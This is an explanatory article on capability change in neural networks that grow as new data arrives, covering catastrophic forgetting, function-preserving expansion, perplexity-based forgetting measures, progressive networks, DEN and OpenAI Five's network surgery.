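# Capability change in models that grow as new training data arrives

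## Forgetting, growth and how capability change is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. To train it, a program feeds it examples, computes the error of each output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In the textbook procedure, the developer has all the data at the start, trains the network once and then leaves the weights unchanged.

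Incremental learning, or continual learning, means training a model on data that arrives in stages, such as this month's news, a new programming language or another year of medical papers. Model growth, or expansion, means adding parameters to a trained network and then training it further. Some developers combine the two by enlarging the network when new data arrives, so that it can learn the new material without forgetting the old.

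Research on continual learning is usually motivated by the cost of retraining. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that training a finished network on the new data alone does not work, and that continued training on old and new data together often disappoints, so companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals. Continual learning also matters for safety, because a test result describes only the version of the model that was tested, and later training can change the model more than the developer intended. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a benchmark on which training aligned language models on a sequence of new tasks eroded their general ability, instruction following and safety alignment.

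### Forgetting in a network with two weights

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. It can happen in a network with only two weights, which takes inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at zero. The old task has a single example, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2. Training moves both weights equally and stops at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1. The new task also has a single example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, training leaves w₂ unchanged and raises w₁ to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but its output for the old input has changed from 2 to 3 + 1 = 4.

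This outcome was avoidable, because the weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 answer both examples correctly. Alternating between the two examples during training finds these weights, but training on the new example alone does not, since the error on the old one no longer enters the calculation. Van de Ven and colleagues make the same point about full-sized networks. A network that forgets when trained on two tasks in sequence can learn both when their training data are interleaved, so a lack of capacity cannot be the whole explanation for forgetting.

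In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen showed that a neural network can lose an old task while learning a new one. Their network first learned to add one to single digits and then to add two. After a single round of training on the second set, it could no longer answer the first. This contradicted a 1986 conjecture by Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors that the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Language models forget in the same way. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 2 million parameters on four exercises in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. As the model learned each new exercise, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed completely.

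### Three remedies

The usual remedies fall into three groups, and all of them can be tried on the two-weight network.

One way to reduce forgetting is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for the old task. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how important each weight was and adds a quadratic penalty, scaled by that importance, for moving the weight from its old value.

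Replay mixes samples of old data into the training on new data. These samples can be generated instead of stored. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of their model before each new exercise, generated old exercises from that copy and trained on those as well, and the forgetting in their four-exercise experiment disappeared.

The remaining option is to add parameters for the new task and protect the old ones. Progressive neural networks do this by giving each new task its own column of layers.

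| Training of the two-weight network | w₁ | w₂ | Old example (right answer 2) | New example (right answer 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old example only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Then the new example, no remedy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Then the new example, with a penalty as strong as the new error | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Then the new example, with replay of the old | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Then the new example, old weights frozen and one unit added | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

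The added unit in the last row outputs x₁ − x₂ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and it feeds into the answer with a weight of 2. It outputs 0 for the old example and 1 for the new one, so it adds the missing 2 to the new answer and leaves the old answer unchanged. The penalty does worst here because it holds w₂ in place when w₂ has to change, which leaves the network wrong on both examples. This toy example puts penalties at a disadvantage, since a large network has many weights that hardly matter to the old task and that a penalty leaves free to change. But it shows that a remedy for forgetting can create a trade-off that the network's size did not require.

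*Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (Parisi, Kemker and colleagues, 2018) describes the general problem as the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which a system must be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough that the new information does not destroy the old.

### When a fixed size forces a trade

Penalties and replay keep the number of weights fixed, which limits how much information a model can hold. Marek and colleagues cite estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for modern language models. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters can hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Once training has filled that capacity, the model has to lose some of what it has stored to learn anything new.

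They tested this with English and Spanish text. Two models of 6 million parameters went through pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. One saw 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the other saw 17,000, which brought it close to saturation. Both then trained on Spanish with a form of replay that penalized changes in their predictions on text they had generated beforehand. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish with no loss in English. The nearly saturated model could improve its Spanish only by losing some English, and the strength of the penalty determined the trade-off. Among models of different sizes that reached the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, but replay made a bigger difference than size.

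*Grow, Don't Overwrite* (Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off in a fixed-capacity model as zero-sum, since any capacity the model uses for remembering is unavailable for learning. That fits the saturated model above but not the other one. Marek and colleagues argue that the trade-off depends on whether the training objective contains any signal to retain the old data and whether the model has spare capacity. Saturation is not unusual, however, because developers who want a model that is cheap to run make it small and train it for a long time, on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the 7 to 20 that make the best use of training compute.

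The case for growth is strongest when a model has little spare capacity, or when the old data are gone and nothing else can replace them. Adding parameters does not prevent forgetting by itself, because training will still change the old weights if it is free to do so. Ratcliff (1990) added hidden units to his networks and found no reduction in interference.

### Growing a network without changing its outputs

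Adding parameters carries a risk of its own. A trained network is a finely adjusted object, and new units with random weights inject noise into it. Researchers call the resulting damage growth-induced forgetting, meaning loss of earlier ability that comes from the expansion and not from the new data. The standard defence is function-preserving expansion: build the larger network so that, before any further training, it gives the same outputs as the smaller one. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, gave the idea its definition. If the small network computes f(x; θ) with parameters θ, choose parameters θ′ for the large network g so that

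$$f(x;\theta) = g(x;\theta') \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Width expansion makes a layer larger and preserves the network's output by copying hidden units and dividing their outgoing weights among the copies. For example, a hidden unit with output h and an outgoing weight of 0.6 contributes 0.6h to the next layer. A second unit with the same incoming weights also outputs h. If each unit has an outgoing weight of 0.3, the next layer still receives 0.3h + 0.3h = 0.6h. This holds for any input and any number of identical units, provided that the original outgoing weight is divided by that number.

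Depth expansion adds layers. Chen and colleagues insert a layer that starts as the identity, passing its input on unchanged, and let training alter it. This works with rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero, because applying them twice gives the same result as applying them once. It fails with some other common units, such as the logistic sigmoid, because no layer of those units can represent the identity over the required range.

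The drawback of copying a unit is that the two copies stay identical when training resumes. The update to a unit's outgoing weight depends on the unit's output and the error in the next layer. The update to its incoming weights depends on the inputs, that same error and the outgoing weight. All of these are equal for the two copies, so both receive the same updates at every step. For example, if the first step lowers one outgoing weight from 0.3 to 0.28, it lowers the other to 0.28 too. The second copy therefore adds parameters and computation without letting the network represent anything new.

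Chen and colleagues make the copies differ by adding a little random noise to the weights of every copy except the first, so the larger network matches the smaller one only approximately. They found the noise unnecessary when training already includes randomness of the right kind, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Another method is to freeze the original unit while its copy trains. The two then differ after the first update, and the larger network can match the smaller one exactly at the start. Adila and colleagues do this in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

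In their main test of widening, Chen and colleagues first trained an image classifier with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, then widened it to the standard size. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as a standard network trained from scratch, but sooner. Chen and colleagues wrote that it is always safe to train all the parameters after expansion, since any local improvement is an improvement on the starting point. This applies to error on the current training data, which in their experiments were the same images before and after expansion. If the data change when the network grows, improving the fit to the new data can worsen the fit to the old, even though the expansion itself preserves the network's function.

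### Two reasons for making a model larger

Many developers who grow a model want to save compute on a fixed dataset. In progressive growth, they first train a small network, which takes less compute, then enlarge it and finish training at full size. A common form is layer stacking, which duplicates the layers of a trained model to make a deeper one. In *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), a language model with 7 billion parameters grown this way needed 194 billion tokens to match the loss that ordinary training reached with 300 billion. The full dataset stays available throughout, so developers can reuse any of it.

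The other reason to grow a model is to make room for data that did not exist when training began. Chen and colleagues anticipated this use. They described a lifelong learning system whose training set keeps growing, where a small model suits the early period and a larger one becomes worthwhile later, and they offered their method as a way to enlarge the model without weeks or months of retraining. In *ELLE*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write that earlier methods of progressive growth assumed one static corpus and could not be applied directly to text that arrives domain by domain.

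Most of the cases below concern models that grow to learn from data that arrives later. Evaluating them has to include a comparison with the smaller model as it was before the new data arrived, because expansion puts its old abilities at risk. For progressive growth on a fixed dataset, the obvious comparison is with a large model trained from the start, in terms of compute and final quality.

### Perplexity and two averages built on it

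For language models the most common yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were guessing uniformly among eight options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

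Qin and colleagues built two measures on this for a model that has trained on j domains, one after another. Let PPL<sub>T,i</sub> be the perplexity on held-out text from domain i at training step T, and let PPL<sup>f</sup><sub>i,i</sub> be the perplexity on domain i at the moment when the model finished training on that domain. Then

$$AP = \exp\left(\frac{1}{j}\sum_{i=1}^{j}\log PPL_{T,i}\right), \qquad AP^{+} = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{i=1}^{j-1}\left(PPL_{T,i} - PPL^{f}_{i,i}\right).$$

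AP, the average perplexity, covers all domains so far. AP⁺, the average increased perplexity, covers only the earlier ones and measures forgetting.

Suppose a model has a perplexity of 8 on an old domain when it finishes training on it. After training on a new domain, its perplexity is 10 on the old one and 6 on the new one. AP⁺ is the increase on the old domain, 10 − 8 = 2. AP averages the logarithms of the two current perplexities, which gives their geometric mean, √(10 × 6) ≈ 7.75, slightly below the ordinary average of 8.

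AP alone can hide forgetting, so it needs to be read together with AP⁺. Suppose a second model ends at 8 on the old domain and 7.5 on the new. Its AP is √60 ≈ 7.75, the same as the first model's, but its AP⁺ is zero. It has forgotten nothing but has learned less than the first model.

AP⁺ averages the rise in perplexity over domains, so a rise of 8 in one domain and none in three others gives the same result as a rise of 2 in all four. It also uses raw perplexity points, which makes comparison between different kinds of model unreliable, since a rise of 2 is a 25% worsening for a model that started at 8 but only about 4% for one that started at 46. AP⁺ is usually computed after training on the new domain, so it combines damage from expanding the model with damage from the new data. Separating the two requires testing the enlarged model before that training begins. Even then, average perplexity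 can miss changes in behaviour, such as whether the model refuses a dangerous request.

### Knowledge that disappears and comes back

Every such score describes one checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, give a reason to distrust single checkpoints. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it recalled every fact in both. They then trained it only on biographies of new people, constructed to overlap with set B but not with set A. Recall of B barely fell. Recall of A collapsed early, before the model had learned the new facts, then partly recovered as training on the new biographies continued, and finally declined slowly and permanently. Since the model never saw the A biographies again, the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the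 collapse.

To explain this, they built a much smaller model, a two-layer memory that links each subject to an answer. The network's representations of all subjects share some structure. In the small model, the answers to the new facts all lie in one half of the vocabulary, the same half as the answers in B. The first updates therefore push every representation, old and new, towards that half. The facts in A remain distinct from one another, but the output layer now scores the wrong half of the vocabulary above their answers. The network also has a normalisation step that rescales each representation to a fixed size, so a large common push shrinks the part specific to each fact. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the push hinders their recall too, and further training removes it. The old facts then become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts keep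 accumulating and cause the lasting decline.

When the researchers cancelled the common push in the small model and kept every other change, recall of A came back almost entirely. In a pretrained language model, they restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. The pattern depends on the data. When the new biographies overlapped with both old sets, recall of both declined slowly from the start, with no collapse or recovery. The experiments tested recall of facts, so whether a complex skill would behave the same way remains open.

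When a model scores near zero on a test of a dangerous ability at one checkpoint, a safety tester cannot tell from that score alone whether training erased the ability or only hid it. If the ability is hidden, further training on unrelated material might bring it back.

### What is preserved, and for how long

"The model keeps what it knew" can mean that its original weights do not change, that its internal representations of familiar inputs change little, or that its outputs on those inputs stay the same. Each of these can be true only at the moment of expansion or throughout the training that follows. For each method, we therefore need to know which of them it preserves and for how long.

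Net2Net preserves a network's outputs when expanding it, exactly or approximately depending on the noise. It does not guarantee this once training resumes, because every weight can then change.

A frozen base, in which the original parameters stay fixed while only the added ones train, preserves the original weights for as long as the freeze lasts, but not necessarily the old abilities. Suppose both weights in the two-weight network are frozen at 1 and a unit that outputs x₁ is added, again with an outgoing weight of 2. The network now gets the new example right (1 + 2 = 3), but it gives 2 + 2 = 4 on the old example, the same wrong answer that overwriting produced. Because the original weights have not changed, removing the added unit restores the old answer of 2.

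Internal representations are harder to check because no single number can summarize them. Adila and colleagues identify the attention heads (transformer components that move information between positions in a text) that matter most for a task, sum their activations, and compare the resulting vector before and after training. A close match supports the view that the model still handles the task in the same way. This evidence covers only the tasks they chose and the checkpoint they measured, so untested abilities may have changed.

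## Progressive neural networks: a new column for each task

Progressive neural networks add a separate network for each new task and leave the earlier ones unchanged. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues developed the design at Google DeepMind in *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. They wanted to replace fine-tuning, the usual way to carry knowledge from one task to another, in which the old network is trained further on the new task. Fine-tuning causes forgetting. It also starts from a single network, so an agent that has learned several games has no obvious way to draw on all of them when learning the next one.

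### How a new column reads the old ones

A column is an ordinary deep network with its own output layer. The developer trains column 1 on the first task until it stops improving, then freezes its weights. For the second task the developer creates column 2 with random weights and adds lateral connections, which are extra weights that carry the output of each layer in column 1 into the next layer up in column 2. Training on the second task adjusts column 2 and its lateral connections and nothing else. Column 3 then reads both earlier columns, and so on. The output of layer i in column k is

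$$h_i^{(k)} = f\left(W_i^{(k)}\, h_{i-1}^{(k)} + \sum_{j<k} U_i^{(k:j)}\, h_{i-1}^{(j)}\right).$$

Here h<sub>i−1</sub><sup>(k)</sup> is the list of outputs from the layer below in the same column, and W<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> is the matrix of weights that the column applies to it. The sum runs over all earlier columns j, which are frozen. The output of the layer below in column j is h<sub>i−1</sub><sup>(j)</sup>, and U<sub>i</sub><sup>(k:j)</sup> is the matrix of lateral weights from column j to column k. The function f replaces negative values with zero, and h<sub>0</sub> is the input, such as the game screen, which every column receives. If training drove all lateral weights to zero, column k would be a separate network that had learned its task from scratch.

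In practice Rusu and colleagues replaced the plain lateral weights with small networks that they call adapters. For a fully connected layer, the adapter joins the outputs of all earlier columns into one long list, h<sub>i−1</sub><sup>(<k)</sup>, and compresses it before passing it on:

$$h_i^{(k)} = f\left(W_i^{(k)}\, h_{i-1}^{(k)} + U_i^{(k)}\, f\left(V_i^{(k)}\, \alpha_{i-1}^{(<k)}\, h_{i-1}^{(<k)}\right)\right).$$

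The factor α is a learned scale that starts small, because different columns can produce outputs of very different sizes. The matrix V projects the long list down to the width of a single layer, and U feeds the result into the new column. For convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, a 1×1 convolution does the compressing by mixing the channels at each position separately.

### Why forgetting is zero

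In both equations, column k depends only on itself and on lower-numbered columns. Column 1 therefore depends on no other column, and its weights no longer change, so for the same input it produces exactly the same output after the fifth task as after the first. Frozen weights alone would not guarantee this, as the two-weight network showed, but here each column also has its own output layer, which later columns cannot change.

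A safety test of column 1 remains valid however many columns the developer adds later, which is an unusually strong guarantee. But the user deals with the whole system, which the test doesn't cover. Someone has to tell the network which task it faces so that it can use the right column, and Rusu and colleagues left inferring the task to future work. If the system uses the wrong column for the first task, it still has the old skill but doesn't apply it, and the test of column 1 no longer describes what the user sees.

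### Transfer between games

Since the design itself prevents forgetting, the experiments mostly measured transfer, or how much earlier columns help with a new task. Rusu and colleagues trained agents with A3C, a reinforcement-learning method in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and update one shared set of weights. They scored each agent by its average reward over the whole of training, so that faster learning and a better final result both counted. The transfer score is this average divided by that of a single column trained only on the target task. A score above 100% means earlier training helped, and a score below 100% means it hurt, which researchers call negative transfer.

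The experiments used three groups of tasks. The first was a set of variants of the game Pong, with added noise, a black or white background, a zoomed picture, or an image flipped horizontally, vertically or both ways. The second was a set of Atari games that had little in common, with Pong, River Raid and Seaquest as source games and 12 target games, including Alien, Boxing, Gopher and Star Gunner. The third was a set of 3D mazes in which the agent saw only the view in front of it, gained points for eating items such as apples and lost points for eating others such as mushrooms.

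| Transfer score, mean / median (%) | Pong variants | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column, target task only | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Pretrained column, only the output layer retrained | 35 / 7 | 41 / 21 | 88 / 85 |
| Pretrained column, all layers retrained | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 | 235 / 112 |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 | 185 / 108 |
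| Progressive, two columns | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 | 491 / 114 |
| Progressive, three columns | 222 / 183 | 140 / 111 | – |
| Progressive, four columns | – | 141 / 116 | – |

On the Pong variants, where the tasks are clearly related, progressive networks beat full fine-tuning on both mean and median transfer scores. On Atari, the two-column network and fine-tuning score about the same, and extra columns add only a little. The progressive network is still preferable there because fine-tuning destroys performance on the source game, which the transfer score does not measure. In the mazes, the large gap between mean and median shows that a few tasks account for most of the advantage. Rusu and colleagues found that all the agents learned the simple mazes quickly and that the progressive networks did better on the harder ones.

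Even a frozen column of random weights raises the mean score to 134% on Pong and 185% in the mazes, so part of the gain comes from the extra units rather than from earlier skills. The scores also average the best 3 of 25 training runs with randomly chosen settings, so they reflect what the method can achieve with tuning more than how a typical run performs.

Rusu and colleagues found that progressive networks had positive transfer on eight of the 12 Atari target games and negative transfer on two, while full fine-tuning had positive transfer on five. They do not name the two negative cases in their discussion. They do single out Seaquest followed by Gopher, where transfer was negative only for fine-tuning. The progressive network may have avoided this because it could ignore irrelevant features.

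*Progressive Neural Networks* traced the source of transfer by measuring how sensitive an agent's choice of action was to small changes in each layer of each column. An agent that moved from Pong to a horizontally flipped version reused the old visual layers but had to relearn most of the fully connected layer, because the positions that mattered had moved. An agent that moved from clean to noisy Pong had to relearn some early visual features, while one that moved from noisy to clean Pong could reuse all of them. The order of tasks can therefore change how much a grown model reuses.

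On Atari, transfer was most negative when the new column relied entirely on the old columns' visual layers, and best when it combined old features with new ones. Rusu and colleagues suggest that old features can lead an agent to settle quickly on a poor solution, or can work well enough that it stops exploring. Freezing the old columns preserves earlier skills but can therefore limit how well the model learns a new task.

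### Counting the parameters

The number of lateral connections grows faster than the number of columns. Suppose each column has p parameters and each set of lateral links between two columns also has p. Five tasks need five columns and 10 sets of links, one for each pair of columns, for a total of 15p. For K tasks the total is K(K + 1)/2 × p, or 55p for ten tasks. Separate networks with no links would need 5p for five tasks and 10p for ten.

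Rusu and colleagues report the same kind of growth for their basic design, in which units grow linearly and parameters quadratically with the number of tasks. They also write that adapters keep the number of lateral parameters in each new column to about the size of a single column. If that held exactly, five tasks would need five columns and four sets of adapters, for a total of 9p parameters, where p is the size of one column.

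Counting the matrices separately reconciles the two statements. The compressing matrix V gets wider with every earlier column, so the total number of weights still has a quadratic term, but how soon that term matters depends on the kind of layer. In a convolutional layer, V is a 1×1 convolution, which keeps the term small. With 4×4 filters and m channels in every column, each column has 16m² weights of its own, and each column after the first also needs 16m² for the adapter's matrix U and m² in V for every earlier column. Five tasks then need 80m² + 64m² + 10m² = 154m² weights, about 9.6 times as many as one column. In a fully connected layer of constant width, V has no such saving, and five tasks need 19 times the weights of one column, compared with 15 times for plain lateral connections.

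Running the model also takes more compute as tasks are added. The first task needs only column 1, but the fifth needs all five columns and every lateral connection between them, since column 5 reads from all the others. Much of this capacity may go unused. Rusu and colleagues found that, as columns accumulated, an agent used a smaller fraction of the old features and the newest column's features mattered less. They took this as a sign that a developer could prune many of the lateral connections.

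*Progress & Compress* (2018) keeps the model's size constant. It uses a column to learn the new task, then trains a single shared network to imitate that column, and reuses the column for the next task. Because the shared network's weights change with each new task, the guarantee of zero forgetting no longer holds.

Some comparisons exclude progressive networks because of their computing demands. King, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, tested how well a model trained on one hospital's intensive-care data adapts to other regions of the United States. They left out all methods that expand the network because clinics may lack the resources to run them. However, privacy rules limit the sharing of patient records between clinics, which makes replay less effective, while a frozen column needs no old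 records.

### Negative transfer on robot tasks

In later comparisons, progressive networks also showed no forgetting, but their transfer results were less favourable. Several of these comparisons use Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as pushing an object or opening a door. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for three sequences of these tasks, each with ten random seeds. The progressive network's forgetting was 0.000 in every sequence, and its average performance was 0.619. In the first sequence its performance was 0.760, compared with 0.070 for plain fine-tuning. But it learned new tasks somewhat worse than a network reset before each task. Its forward transfer, which measures this difference, was negative in all three sequences and averaged −0.111.

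*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar results. On its Meta-World task sequence, the two growing methods, a progressive network and the paper's own CompoNet, performed best, but only CompoNet had positive forward transfer. On a task sequence built from the Atari game Space Invaders, the progressive network scored 0.28 below both CompoNet and a simple alternative that fine-tunes one network and saves a copy after each task. Saving copies also prevents forgetting, and the number of copies grows only linearly with the number of tasks.

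Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka (2026), in *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts*, trained an original-style progressive network on 12 Meta-World tasks in a row and compared it with 12 separate networks. The separate networks succeeded in 90.3% of trials on average, and the progressive network in 77.4%. The entire gap comes from the assembly and shelf tasks, where the progressive network scored 0% and the separate networks scored 86.0% and 90.5%. On the other ten tasks, the progressive network averaged about 93% and the separate networks 91%. Small gaps mean little, since these are means over three seeds and the two approaches differ by 5 points even on the first task, where the progressive network has no earlier column to draw on.

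They blame the dense links, which force each new column to take in signals from all earlier ones, related or not. Their own version replaces each dense link matrix with a product of two thin ones, which at rank 8 cuts a link between layers of 400 units from 160,000 weights to 6,400. It also multiplies each link by a learned gate between 0 and 1, which training can turn down when an earlier column is unhelpful. This version averaged 97.8%, with 94.0% on assembly and 91.3% on the shelf task. Since it makes both changes at once, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

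Kushawaha and colleagues also deal with the missing task label. They store a short text description with each column. A small language model reads the user's instruction, splits it into steps and picks a column for each. If the chosen column fails its trials, the language model switches to another, and if none succeeds, the system trains a new column. In one simulation, they withheld the column for opening a drawer. The language model tried the columns for opening a door and for reaching, both failed, and the system trained a new one. On a real robot arm, the full sequence of six steps succeeded in four of five trials, always with the steps in the same order. The columns forget nothing, but the system's behaviour also depends on the language model's choices, which testing each column separately would not cover.

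### Dynamically Expandable Networks

A progressive network adds a column of the same size for every task, even if the task is easy or closely resembles an earlier one. In *Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks*, Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed DEN, a network that reuses and retrains old units where possible and adds new ones only when necessary.

1. **Selective retraining.** The training procedure first connects the new output to the top hidden layer, with a penalty that drives most of these connections to zero. It follows the remaining connections down through the network to find every unit that feeds them, and retrains only the weights of that part.
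2. **Expansion.** If the loss on the new task is still above a set threshold, the procedure adds a fixed number of units to every layer and trains them. A penalty on each new unit's whole group of incoming weights pushes unneeded units to zero, and the procedure then removes them.
3. **Splitting.** Retraining can change what an old unit detects. In Yoon and colleagues' example, a unit that learned the stripes of a zebra may drift when the network has to recognise striped T-shirts. The procedure measures how far each unit's incoming weights have moved. If the distance exceeds another threshold, it splits the unit in two, so that the old and new tasks can each have a version that suits them, and trains the network again.

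Each new unit is also stamped with the number of the task that introduced it. When the network returns to an old task, it does not use units with later stamps. Like a progressive network, it must therefore be told which task it is doing. The loss threshold is an early example of a growth trigger, a rule for when a model should expand.

Yoon and colleagues tested DEN on ten tasks classifying images of rotated and noisy handwritten digits (MNIST-Variation), ten classifying everyday objects (CIFAR-100) and fifty classifying animals (AWA). They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of the target class above a random one from another class. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

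| Average AUROC after the last task | MNIST-Variation | CIFAR-100 | AWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 0.7963 | 0.9345 | 0.9064 |
| Fixed size, penalty on changing weights | 0.7440 | 0.7830 | 0.5454 |
| Progressive network | 0.7817 | 0.8819 | 0.6465 |
| DEN | 0.8131 | 0.9225 | 0.8913 |

DEN came close to the separate networks on two datasets and beat them on the other, using 18.0%, 60.3% and 11.9% of their capacity respectively. The progressive network fell furthest behind on the fifty animal tasks, where Yoon and colleagues suggest the right column size is hardest to predict. Choosing the amount of growth for each task also helped in a separate test on the digits. A variant that chose how many units to keep reached 0.7684 at 1.56 times the size of a reference network, while one that added a fixed 20 units per layer reached 0.7580 at 1.89 times.

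In exchange, DEN gives up progressive networks' guarantee against forgetting. Its old units can change, so Yoon and colleagues had to measure forgetting. With timestamps, performance on old digit tasks did not noticeably decline at any stage, while without them it declined slightly over time. This is a good result, but it covers only ten small tasks, and forgetting would have to be measured again for each further task.

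Which of the two methods performs better also depends on the problem. On the 12 robot tasks of Kushawaha and colleagues, DEN averaged 74.1%, slightly below the original-style progressive network, and scored 0% on both assembly and closing a box. The progressive network also failed on assembly but closed the box in 96.0% of trials.

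## OpenAI Five: enlarging an agent in the middle of training

OpenAI Five grew while learning a single task, the computer game Dota 2, whereas progressive networks and DEN grow between tasks. The game's rules, the agent's inputs and its network all changed during training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes this run, which lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019.

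In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the agent chooses an action about 20,000 times. At each step it reads about 16,000 values that describe what its team can see. These pass through an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries a memory from one step to the next. Five copies of the same network each control one hero. The agent learned by self-play, with 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones. It supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

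### More than twenty surgeries in ten months

OpenAI's engineers began with a simplified version of the game and gradually added items, heroes and actions. They also revised the agent's inputs and its network as they learned what worked. Valve, the game's publisher, kept releasing new versions, and the agent had to play the current one to face human professionals. One update came eight days before the match against OG. Training a new agent to a high level took about two months, so the engineers could not start again after every change.

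Berner and colleagues edited the trained network offline, which they call surgery. The edited network had to fit the new inputs, actions or layer sizes and play as well as the old one, and training then continued. They report more than twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks, and many failed attempts, but their dated list has only 15 entries after the start of training. *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019) gives 18 in one place and 20 in another. The counts probably differ because it is unclear which changes qualify as major.

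| Date | Parameters | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2018 | 43,436,520 | Training starts |
| 18 August 2018 | 43,805,274 | A rule change, and some inputs removed |
| 26 August 2018 | 156,737,674 | LSTM doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 units |
| 12 October 2018 | 156,811,805 | A new item |
| 7 November 2018 | 156,221,309 | A new input, and some obsolete ones removed |
| 20 December 2018 | 157,679,655 | Dota 2 version 7.20 |
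| 23 January 2019 | 158,495,991 | More detailed inputs |
| 5 April 2019 | 158,502,815 | Dota 2 version 7.21 |

Doubling the number of LSTM units accounts for about 98% of the parameters the agent gained. Every unit in a recurrent layer connects to every other, so doubling the units quadruples these connections. The run therefore had one large expansion, eight weeks in, and many small edits before and after it that mostly changed what the agent could observe.

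### Which changes could be exact

When the game and the inputs stay the same, surgery can meet the standard of function preservation that Chen and colleagues set for Net2Net. Berner and colleagues did this differently, however. Instead of copying units and splitting their outgoing weights, they gave new units random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. If a layer computes y = W₁x + B₁ and the next layer computes z = W₂y + B₂, the enlarged weights are

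$$\hat W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} W_1 \\ R \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat B_1 = \begin{bmatrix} B_1 \\ R' \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} W_2 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

where R and R′ hold random numbers. The new units produce random outputs, but the next layer multiplies them by zero, so z is the same as before.

New units can learn even though their outgoing weights start at zero. Their random outputs are generally not zero, so the first update changes their outgoing weights, and later updates change their incoming weights too. The units also develop differently because each starts with different random incoming weights, which avoids the problem of identical copies in Net2Net. If a unit's incoming weights and bias were also zero, it would output zero, its outgoing weights would not be updated either, and it would never learn.

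Most surgeries changed the inputs, and a similar method works for these surgeries. For example, the engineers added three numbers that give the time until certain creatures and bonuses appear on the map. They set the weights from these numbers to zero, so the agent acted exactly as before in any state of the game. Training could then change the weights if the information proved useful.

Doubling the LSTM could not preserve the agent's behavior exactly, because each unit in a recurrent layer feeds back into the layer at the next step, and Berner and colleagues found no way to separate the new units from the old ones. Random new weights of normal size would have disturbed the agent's play, and zeros would have left the new units permanently identical to one another. They used small random weights, at the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's skill rating.

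Removing parts was harder than adding them, because deleting parameters usually changes the network's outputs. So the engineers often left obsolete inputs in place and set them to a constant.

### Phasing in what could not be exact

No edit to the network can preserve its function when the game itself offers new actions. For these changes, Berner and colleagues started with no training games that used the new feature and slowly raised the share to 100%. They learned to do this from their experience with buyback, an action for a hero who has died, which a hand-written script had controlled until then. When they gave the agent control of buyback all at once, it used the action worse than the script had. It then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its overall skill fell. With a gradual introduction, they could watch the agent's rating, and if it fell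 they went back and tried again more slowly. New versions of Dota 2 needed less care because the old agent usually played well enough under the new rules to adapt.

Restarting training was also risky because the training algorithm keeps running averages of past updates for every parameter, and these averages don't fit a network whose shape has changed. Berner and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to zero for the first several hours after surgery so that the averages could settle. They also had to perform surgery on all the stored older versions that served as training opponents. If an inexact surgery weakened those versions, the agent would train against weaker opponents than before.

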